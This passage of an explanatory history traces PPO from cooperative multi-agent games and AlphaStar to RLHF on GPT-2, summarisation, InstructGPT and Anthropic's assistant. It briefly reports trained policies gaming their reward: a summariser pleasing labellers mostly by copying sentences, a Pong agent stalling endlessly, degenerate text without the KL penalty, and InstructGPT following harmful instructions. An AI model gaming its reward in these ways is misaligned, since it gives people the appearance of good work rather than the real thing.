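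"The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games" compared two versions of PPO. MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) has a centralised critic, which uses global information, while IPPO (independent PPO) gives the critic only what the agent can observe. The tasks were simple movement and communication puzzles, StarCraft battles, short football scenarios, and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A leading off-policy rival was QMix, which learns the value of each agent's actions and combines these values into one for the team.

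The table shows win rates in some StarCraft battles and success rates in two football scenarios. In football, every agent already sees the full state, so the two versions of PPO are the same.

| Task | MAPPO | IPPO | QMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 10 units against 11 | 96.9 | 93.0 | 95.3 |
| StarCraft, 6 against 8 | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| Football, difficult counter-attack | 77.4 | same | 3.2 |
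| Football, corner | 65.5 | same | 16.1 |

Yu and colleagues tuned QMix over as many settings as MAPPO, which makes the comparison more convincing than one against an untuned baseline. But RODE, a more elaborate off-policy method, did better than MAPPO on some of the hard maps when both had the same number of samples. On one of these maps, RODE won 89.8% of its battles while MAPPO won 51.6%, and MAPPO reached 90.6% only with further training.

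The advice that came out of these experiments differs from common practice with a single agent:

- Rescale the critic's targets by a running average and spread, because returns change a lot as the team improves.
- Give the critic both the global state and the agent's own observations, without unnecessary duplication.
- Go through each batch at most ten times on hard tasks and 15 on easy ones, preferably without splitting it into minibatches.
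- Keep the clipping range below 0.2.
- Collect a large batch, but stop enlarging it once performance no longer improves.

Ten passes over an undivided batch make ten gradient steps, compared with 320 per batch in PPO's original robot experiments. Splitting the data into four minibatches made MAPPO fail on every StarCraft map selected for that test. The researchers suspect that fewer updates and tighter clipping help by slowing the changes teammates must adapt to. The experiments do not isolate this cause, since smaller and more accurate updates can also help a single agent.

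The centralised critic helped in some games but made little difference in others. In two-player Hanabi, MAPPO and IPPO both averaged about 24 points out of 25, but with five players MAPPO averaged 23.0 and IPPO 20.8. The two performed similarly on most StarCraft maps, and Sun and colleagues also found little difference after adjusting the clipping range to team size. Their analysis suggests this is because a perfectly trained local critic predicts the centralised critic's average prediction over everything the agent cannot see, so both lead to the same policy objective. Any benefit must then come from how easily and accurately the critic learns in practice, and hide-and-seek suggests that this benefit can be decisive.

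### AlphaStar and its league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the full game of StarCraft II, is the best-known game-playing agent of the period that did not use PPO. DeepMind announced in October 2019 that AlphaStar had reached the game's top league with no restrictions on the game itself (*AlphaStar*, 2019). It ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020).

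AlphaStar also had a policy and a critic that saw information hidden from the policy. But *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the project's main paper, describes an update closer to the older advantage actor-critic method (A2C) than to PPO, adapted to learn from stored games. Its V-trace component weights old experience by the probability ratio but caps the weight.

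AlphaStar and OpenAI Five differed more in their training process than in their update rule. AlphaStar began by imitating expert human games, whereas OpenAI Five started from random parameters. AlphaStar then trained in a *league* that included specialist opponents, which OpenAI Five did not have. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the league's three kinds of agent. Main agents were meant to become strong all-round players. Main exploiters played only against the main agents, looking for weaknesses, while league exploiters played against the whole pool of past and present agents.

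Nobody compared the two approaches on the same game, so it is unclear which was better. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a smaller reimplementation of AlphaStar's method, provides some evidence that the update rule was not the most important factor. It replaced V-trace with PPO and still produced an agent that consistently beat its earlier versions.

### Two players and hidden information

Like OpenAI Five's games against its past versions, the league was meant to keep training from cycling through the same strategies. The only safe strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to randomise, and many larger games with hidden information also require some randomness. Researchers therefore doubted that ordinary policy-gradient self-play could work in such games, and built algorithms based on game theory instead.

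*Fictitious play* repeatedly trains a best response to the average of all earlier policies. *Double oracle* methods train best responses to the best mixture of earlier policies. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* tracks how much better the other actions would have been at each decision. All three have convergence guarantees in their original forms, but each best response in the first two may require solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem. Adapting counterfactual regret minimisation to neural networks tends to make its estimates noisy or limit which situations the training data covers.

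In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) questioned whether these additions were necessary. Magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method that had already done well in hidden-information games, raises the expected reward, keeps the policy somewhat random and limits the size of each update. PPO does the same with its advantages, entropy bonus and clipping. The researchers suspected that earlier comparisons had used too small an entropy bonus, a setting carried over from single-agent tasks.

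*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can approach an equilibrium of an imperfect-information game in self-play. The proof covers a version of the game with an added term that regularises the policies, and it applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last.

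Winning matches is a poor measure when A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. Rudolph and colleagues instead measured *exploitability*, the average amount that a perfect opponent would win:

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

J is the first player's expected return, and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock has an exploitability of 1. Choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each lowers it to 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. Choosing all three equally often lowers it to 0. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a game as large as Dota 2, so researchers have to use match records instead.

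The researchers wrote programs that compute it exactly for five medium-sized games. One is a version of Liar's Dice, and the other four are versions of tic-tac-toe or small-board Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish. The researchers tested seven algorithms with 50 settings each, running every setting three times per game. They then reran each algorithm's five best settings for each game with ten new random seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs of ten million steps each.

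PPO, magnetic mirror descent and a third general policy-gradient method performed about equally well, and none of the other four algorithms did better. The fictitious-play method and R-NaD, which DeepMind had used for the board game Stratego, came close in some games. The double-oracle method occasionally found an exact equilibrium in one Hex game but did poorly in most of the others, and the regret-based method was never competitive. Direct matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

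The researchers had predicted this result and tuned the rival methods themselves, so they published all the settings and runs for others to check. They do not consider their hypothesis proved, because four of the five games are similar, the study included only one algorithm from each game-theoretic family, and preliminary tests suggested that all the methods would keep improving after ten million steps. They also released the exploitability programs so that developers of other algorithms could test improved versions on the same games.

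## From games to text: PPO and human preferences, 2017 to 2020

A program can compute a reward from the rules of Dota 2, StarCraft II or hide-and-seek, but no such rules determine whether a summary is good or a story sounds cheerful. People can judge these things, but a policy may need millions of rewards, far more than people can give. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore trains a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which of two results people would prefer, and the policy learns from its predictions. Researchers first made RLHF work with deep networks in games and simulated robots, without PPO, and two years later used it with PPO on language models.

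### A reward learned from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw the score of their game. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the one they preferred, declared a tie or skipped the pair. Meanwhile, the agent kept practising and a reward model kept learning from the growing set of judgments.

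The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If these numbers add up to R_A for clip A and R_B for clip B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Training minimises the loss −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, and Elo ratings in chess work similarly.

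Suppose the totals are 1.2 for clip A and 0.2 for clip B. The model predicts that the person will choose A with a probability of 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and training moves the two totals slightly further apart. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient is 2.7 times as large and points the other way. Over many comparisons, the differences between totals come to reflect how consistently people prefer one kind of behaviour to another. A difference of 0 means an even split, and a difference of 3 means that 95% would choose the clip with the higher total.

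The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change them. The researchers therefore rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the agent used them. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95% and prevents a careless answer from pushing the rewards to extremes. The final reward was the average of three models' outputs. The researchers asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the three models' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

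Christiano and colleagues used A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots, rather than PPO, whose paper came out a month later. They preferred policy-gradient methods because they wanted an algorithm that could cope with a reward model that changes throughout training. They adjusted only one of the usual settings, TRPO's entropy bonus, because TRPO may explore too little when the reward changes.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, it beat a standard agent trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking a car, while the score rises only when the agent overtakes one. The researchers also taught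 a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

The method was cheap enough to be practical. An Atari run used about $25 of computation, and its labels would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. But people had to keep judging new behaviour as the agent changed. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball in play endlessly.

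### Fine-tuning GPT-2

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next token of web pages. The experiments used the 774-million-parameter version on four tasks. In two of them, the model read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24, either in a cheerful style or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts in up to 75 tokens.

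For each text x, a person saw four outputs y₀ to y₃ and chose the best, so that one reading of the text could serve several comparisons. If the person chose output b, the loss for that judgment is

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

(The published formula omits the minus sign.) With two outputs instead of four, this loss would be the same as the one for the clips, except that the reward model gives one score to each whole output.

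In an earlier version, people gave ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the policy improved.

The reward model began as a copy of the language model with a new output layer, since judging text requires understanding it. The researchers tried and failed to train the reward model and the policy as one network. The policy learned from two million outputs while the reward model had at most 60,000 human judgments, and repeating those judgments often enough to make up the difference led to overfitting.

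"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" trained the policy with PPO2, an implementation in OpenAI's public Baselines library. The discount factor γ was 1, so a reward at the end of an output counted fully for its first token. Each batch contained 1,024 outputs for the style tasks and 512 for the summaries. PPO went through each batch four times without splitting it up, taking four gradient steps, of which clipping could affect only the last three. A run took about 7,800 gradient steps for style and 15,600 for summaries, compared with about seven million for OpenAI Five.

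### The KL penalty

PPO did not maximise the reward model's score alone. The full reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\left[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \rho(y|x)\right]$$

where π is the policy, ρ is the frozen model from which it started (the *reference model*) and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the difference in brackets is the KL divergence between π and ρ, measured in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

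For the cheerful style, the researchers allowed the policy to diverge from the reference model by 10 nats. At that divergence, the policy gives one of its typical continuations about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times the probability that the reference model gives it. Over 24 tokens, this is a factor of only about 1.5 per token, so modest changes at each token add up to a very different distribution over whole continuations.

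Ziegler and colleagues give the penalty three purposes:

- It works as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy from producing the same text every time.
- It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned, where its scores are most reliable.
- In the style tasks, it is part of the goal. People judged only the style, and the penalty was there to keep the text coherent and on topic.

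Writing out the average penalty shows how the first and third purposes are related:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}\right] = \beta\,S[\pi] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\rho]$$

The first term is the entropy of the policy, as in PPO's ordinary entropy bonus. The second rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Policies trained with no penalty, or with only an entropy bonus, produced strings of cheerful fragments such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily", so the second term is essential to preserve language.

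For a fixed reward model, the best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model writes a dull continuation with probability 0.9 and a cheerful one with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 and 1. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.5, the weights are 0.9 for the dull continuation and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 for the cheerful one, so the best policy writes the cheerful one 45% of the time. With β = 0.1, that rises to more than 99.9%. Without the penalty, the best policy would always write the cheerful one.

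In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) interprets this as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior and the reward supplies evidence about what people want. On this view, the penalty helps define the distribution that training should reach, and PPO is one way to approach it. In a test with a smaller model and an artificial reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that PPO was well short of the best policy after two million outputs, but that further training closed most of the gap.

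The same β could lead to quite different divergences in runs that differed only in their random seed, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β automatically:

$$e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL} - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

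For vivid description, the target divergence was 6 nats. A measured divergence of 9 nats is 50% over the target, but the formula caps the error at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 6.6 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. Even at the maximum rate, β takes 35 adjustments to double, whereas the adaptive penalty in the 2017 PPO paper could double in one.

The 2017 penalty limited only how much the policy changed in each batch, so the policy could still drift arbitrarily far over thousands of batches. The penalty on the distance from ρ limits the total drift.

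### Style and summaries

The style tasks needed little human data. With 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the fine-tuned model to the starting model 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. The researchers also trained a policy on the score of a classifier that distinguished positive product reviews from negative ones. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human judgments to the one trained on the classifier's score 77% of the time, even though cheerfulness seems easy for a classifier to measure.

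The summaries gave a less straightforward result. The table shows how often labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 judgments to each alternative:

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 96% | 91% |
| Model trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model that beat human writers but lost to the source's first three sentences worked mostly by copying whole sentences, and had not learned to summarise in the usual sense. It copied 71% of its sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news. It chose which sentences to copy, and usually skipped greetings and other preliminaries. Copying also kept its summaries accurate. In a check of 30 texts of each kind, the researchers found 26 of its Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared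 with 8 and 19 for the model that imitated human summaries.

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the human data, since labellers who mainly checked for copying could work quickly. When two of the researchers judged the same Reddit summaries, they made the same choice out of four 61% of the time. A researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time, and random choice would give 25%. (The main text puts the second figure at 46%, which the appendix gives as the agreement between two labellers.)

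Collecting the data during training had made quality control harder. The system retrained the reward model 19 times on new judgments while PPO was running, so by the time the researchers noticed an unreliable labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. A fault in any part of the system also stopped everything. Fresh judgments seemed to help with summaries, but for the style tasks, judgments of the starting model's outputs worked just as well. The researchers decided to collect judgments in large batches in future and keep the reward model fixed while PPO trained.

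### Larger models and a separate critic

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) carried out that plan. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work continually. When comparing pairs of summaries, labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

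The models had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters and the design of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts.
2. A copy of it became the reward model and learned from about 65,000 comparisons, each between two summaries.
3. PPO trained the policy on the reward model's score, minus the KL penalty, with the imitating model as the reference.

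Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that already wrote summaries, while the main runs of 2019 had started from GPT-2's general ability. They also gave the critic a complete network of its own. In OpenAI Five, the policy and the critic shared most of their network, and the GPT-2 work had also combined them. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the two shared a network, the critic's early updates could damage the language ability that the policy had gained in pretraining, which is not a risk for an agent that starts from random parameters.

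The critic started as a copy of the reward model. This is a sensible choice because the critic's task is to predict, from an unfinished summary, the score the reward model will give the finished one. But the arrangement takes a lot of compute. The policy, critic, reward model and reference model were all the same size, so the larger run involved four networks with about 27 billion parameters in total, and it took about 320 GPU-days.

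Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large but trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached about 70%, partly because its summaries were longer, and about 65% after correcting for length. Labellers also gave its summaries the top overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human summaries and 20% for those of a model of the same size trained by imitation.

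The policy also summarized news articles well, although it had never trained on them. Its summaries were almost as good as those of a model of the same size trained on human-written news summaries, and were about half as long.

These results strongly support training on human judgments rather than on existing summaries. The researchers could not afford to collect an equally expensive set of carefully written summaries, so the results don't show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations. Neither this study nor the GPT-2 one compared PPO with another policy-gradient method, so A2C or TRPO might have done as well with the same reward model.

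### How writing differs from playing Dota

The update rule was the same for OpenAI Five and GPT-2, but nearly everything around it had changed:

| | OpenAI Five | GPT-2 with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Action | a game command, from 8,000 to 80,000 combinations | a token, from 50,257 |
| Actions per episode | about 20,000 | 24 for style, up to 75 for summaries |
| Source of reward | a formula based on events in the game | a model of human judgments |
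| Timing of reward | throughout the game | a score for the finished text |
| Opponent | current and past versions of itself | none |
| Simulator | the game, on up to 172,800 CPUs | none |
| Hidden information | most of the map | none in the text |
| Starting policy | random parameters | a trained language model |
| Steps per batch | 1 to 3 million | about 25,000 for style |

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about as many possible actions at each step as OpenAI Five had in Dota 2. OpenAI Five had already handled that many, though only by splitting each command into several smaller choices.

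Episode length makes a much larger difference. With λ = 0.95, GAE directly covers about 20 steps, which is a thousandth of a Dota game but most of a 24-token continuation. In Dota, credit for actions with distant benefits therefore depended on the critic. In a short text, the final score reaches most of the tokens directly, so training depends much less on the critic. The critic is still needed to turn that single score into a separate advantage for each token.

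The late reward is therefore less of a handicap than it seems. Unlike OpenAI Five, the text experiments needed little reward shaping. The one hand-written rule gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place and any summary without a line break.

Text generation needs no game simulator, because the state after each action is the old text plus the new token. The main costs are running the networks and paying people to judge samples, and the reward model makes the human judgments affordable. In the style tasks, 5,000 judgments supported two million episodes, or 400 episodes per judgment.

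Training without an opponent removes a difficulty, but it also removes a benefit of self-play, in which the test automatically gets harder as the policy improves. A fixed reward model does not change as the policy improves, and it may be least accurate on the new kinds of text that the policy learns to write. Retraining the reward model on human judgments of the latest outputs serves a somewhat similar purpose to updating the opponent, but each update takes human time.

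The starting policy matters most. OpenAI Five could begin by playing at random because that sometimes earns a little gold. Random tokens almost never earn anything, because hardly any of the roughly 10¹¹³ sequences of 24 tokens are sentences. A pretrained policy writes plausible text from the first batch, so reinforcement learning only has to adjust the probabilities of texts that the model can already produce. This helps explain why a few thousand updates were enough. The KL penalty had no counterpart in Dota because the starting policy there had no skill worth preserving.

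### Did Dota lead to the choice of PPO?

PPO's route from Dota 2 to language models looks like a direct succession, since the same laboratory used it for both and the GPT-2 paper appeared in the same year as the match against OG. Several people also connect the projects:

| | PPO paper | Baselines code | Berner and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
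| Alec Radford | author | author | thanked | author | author |
| John Schulman | author | author | – | – | – |
| Filip Wolski | author | – | author | – | – |
| Chris Hesse | – | author | author | – | thanked |
| Szymon Sidor | – | author | author | – | – |
| Scott Gray | – | – | author | thanked | thanked |
| Christopher Berner | – | – | author | – | thanked |
| Paul Christiano | – | – | thanked | author | author |

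Radford is the clearest link, as a co-author of the PPO paper and both language-model papers. The Dota team thanked him and Christiano for technical discussions. The language-model researchers in turn thanked three members of the Dota team: Gray for writing fast GPU code and helping with low-precision training, and Hesse and Berner for supporting the computing infrastructure. These connections show that the groups knew each other's work, but not why anyone chose PPO.

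The work on language models did not depend on success in Dota, and the dates suggest that the two efforts had a common origin rather than one leading to the other. Christiano has recalled that Radford helped him build a prototype with an older type of language model in mid-2017, a year before OpenAI Five played its first matches. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, another author of the GPT-2 paper, started a larger team to pursue the work in 2018. Christiano wanted to get a basic alignment method working so that researchers could study its failures and build more ambitious methods on it.

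The code suggests the same. Ziegler and colleagues used the public Baselines library from 2017 rather than Rapid, the system that trained OpenAI Five, and their reference list includes nothing about Dota. Even before PPO, Christiano preferred policy-gradient methods because they tolerate a changing reward.

On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Greg Brockman described Dota's influence in terms of scale in general and did not mention PPO. He said that OpenAI first really saw the benefits of scale in the Dota project, where Jakub Pachocki and Sidor led the machine-learning work. He said the team began with 16 processor cores and kept doubling the number, and performance kept doubling too. When the interviewer suggested that OpenAI had then looked for other problems on which more computation would help, Brockman agreed that this was roughly right.

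Schulman, PPO's first author, does not seem to have brought it to language models at this stage either. Christiano wrote, in the discussion of his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that Schulman was focused on reinforcement learning and turned to language models after the success of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Manke, who interviewed Schulman for the University of California, Berkeley, reports that he later led the team that developed ChatGPT.

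The GPT-2 researchers most likely chose PPO because it was already OpenAI's standard policy-gradient method, tested code was available, and someone who had helped develop it was on the project. The Dota project probably added to their confidence in it. Berner and colleagues had considered other policy-gradient methods, Q-learning and evolutionary strategies early on, and PPO was the first method to make progress. But the GPT-2 researchers would have had good reason to try PPO even without the Dota project.

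## PPO becomes the standard optimiser for chat assistants, 2021 to 2023

The preference-trained models of 2019 and 2020 each did one job, such as summarising Reddit posts. Over the next three years, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta used much the same method to train assistants that respond to almost any request. The last stage of training was usually PPO, with the same basic loop as in the summarisation work.

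### One update with four networks

Two of the four networks learn, the policy and the critic, while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen.

An update starts with a batch of prompts. The policy generates an answer to each, and the reward model gives each answer a single score. The reference model computes its own probability for each token in the answer. A token's *log-ratio* is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Each token's reward is −β times its log-ratio, which spreads the KL penalty over the answer, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score.

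Suppose the policy writes a three-token answer that scores 1.2, with β = 0.1 and no discount:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| KL term (−β × log-ratio) | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| Reward-model score | – | – | 1.20 |
| Reward | −0.05 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Surprise δ | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
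| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The policy gives the first token e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times the reference model's probability, which results in a penalty of 0.05. It gives the second token a lower probability than the reference model does, which adds a small bonus. The rewards from the first token onward add up to 1.07. The critic had predicted 0.6, so the first token's advantage at λ = 1 is 0.47.

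The choice of λ hardly matters in a short answer but matters a great deal in a long one. With λ = 0.95, the critic's prediction error at the end of a 200-token answer counts toward the first token's credit with a weight of about 0.00004. Early tokens then get almost all their credit from changes in the critic's predictions, as early moves did in Dota 2. The move from 24-token continuations to full answers therefore made training depend on the critic again.

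Most implementations then *whiten* the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) includes this among 25 details used to reproduce OpenAI's summarisation work. If the three tokens were the whole batch, whitening would turn 0.44, 0.41 and 0.20 into 0.84, 0.56 and −1.41. PPO would then make the third token less probable, even though it turned out better than the critic predicted. A real batch contains thousands of tokens, and PPO likewise reinforces those whose advantage is above the batch average.

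PPO now takes its gradient steps on the clipped objective. The probability ratio in this objective compares the current policy with the version that generated the answer, so it starts at 1 for all three tokens, even though the policy already gives the third token 2.7 times the probability that the reference model does. Meanwhile, the critic learns to predict 1.04, 1.11 and 1.10, which are its old predictions plus the advantages computed with λ = 0.95. The system then discards the answers and starts again with new prompts.

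### InstructGPT

OpenAI applied this loop to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could continue text but often ignored what the user wanted. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the result InstructGPT. John Schulman, PPO's first author, was on the team. Training had three stages:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set contained about 13,000 prompts.
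2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. PPO trained the policy on 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, using only the reward model's scores.

Ranking is efficient because ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs. But when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, since each answer could appear in up to eight separate updates. They solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together.

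During the short PPO stage, the policy generated 256,000 answers in batches of 512. The researchers split each batch into eight minibatches and trained on it once, for a total of 500 batches and 4,000 gradient steps. The GPT-2 experiments had used each batch four times.

InstructGPT's policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters were all trained with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. Each policy's critic was also that size and started as a copy of the reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the critic, and using it would have required much more compute.

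Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions. On tasks that required using only the information supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

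GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so comparing InstructGPT with it measures the combined effect of all three training stages. Comparing InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model that had only imitated the contractors better measures the effect of the reward model and PPO. InstructGPT won that comparison 73% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the policy had not merely learned the tastes of a few people. But like the summarisation team, Ouyang and colleagues tried no reinforcement-learning algorithm other than PPO.

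InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions. When the prompt asked for offensive text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness.

### Repairing lost skills

PPO made the model worse at some things it had not practised. Scores fell on reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on a test of common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and on translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an *alignment tax*. To reduce it, Ouyang and colleagues added ordinary language-model training to the objective:

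$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\pi(z)\right]$$

Here R is the usual reward, including the KL penalty, with β = 0.02. In the second term, z is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data, and the objective rises when the policy gives that text a higher probability. The weight κ was 27.8, and training used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy generated.

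This version, called PPO-ptx, reduced the performance drops on all the tests and scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers liked its answers about as much as those of plain PPO.

A stronger KL penalty worked less well than the pretraining term, though it seems simpler. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD, probably because it measures change only on the policy's own answers to customers' prompts. A policy can stay close to the reference model on those answers and still change its behaviour on other text, which the pretraining term samples directly.

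In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. PPO lowered the model's score on an exam covering 52 subjects, and mixing in pretraining data made the drop smaller.

### The cost beside OpenAI Five

Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO-ptx took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for the imitation stage and 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. OpenAI Five's optimisers used 770 petaflop/s-days, almost 13 times as much as InstructGPT's PPO stage.

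The two compute totals cover different things. OpenAI Five's leaves out the computation that ran the games and chose the actions, and Ouyang and colleagues do not break theirs down. OpenAI Five also started from random parameters, while InstructGPT started from GPT-3. With GPT-3's pretraining included, InstructGPT took nearly five times as much computation as OpenAI Five's optimisers.

Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went into the pretraining term. Training used eight pretraining examples for each of 256,000 answers, or about two million in total. If each example filled the model's 2,048-token context, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 51 petaflop/s-days. Reinforcement learning itself may therefore have used only around ten.

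### Anthropic's assistant

A month after the InstructGPT paper, the AI company Anthropic described a similar assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The company used PPO on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Three of the paper's co-authors, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, had earlier studied batch sizes with OpenAI's Dota team.

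Crowdworkers talked to a model and, at each turn, chose between two replies. In one set of conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply, which let them explore how far the model would go. The company collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons.

Anthropic replaced the stage in which contractors write example answers with *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave as if a prompt full of good example conversations came before every request. Anthropic's KL coefficient was only 0.001. The divergence was typically below 100 nats, keeping the penalty below 0.1. Since a score difference of 0.1 moves the predicted preference from 50% to only 52.5%, Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. With InstructGPT's coefficient,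 a divergence of 100 nats would have lowered the score by 2 points.

For much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. One would expect this for small changes to a policy, because the KL divergence grows with the square of the change while the reward grows in direct proportion to it.

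In Anthropic's experiments, the effect on benchmarks depended on model size. Small models scored lower after training, as InstructGPT had. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters needed no pretraining term to improve on nearly all the tests when the prompt contained no examples, and to score about the same as before when it contained some. OpenAI and Anthropic used mostly different tests, which may explain much of the disagreement. But on HellaSwag, which both used, plain PPO lowered OpenAI's scores while Anthropic's larger models improved, so the alignment tax does not seem to be an unavoidable result of using PPO.

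Anthropic also returned to collecting judgments of the newest policy's answers. The GPT-2 researchers had struggled to do this while PPO was running, but Anthropic worked in separate rounds of about a week. In each round, it trained a policy, let crowdworkers talk to it, and then trained a new reward model and policy from scratch on all the data. It kept several versions in use at once because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied.

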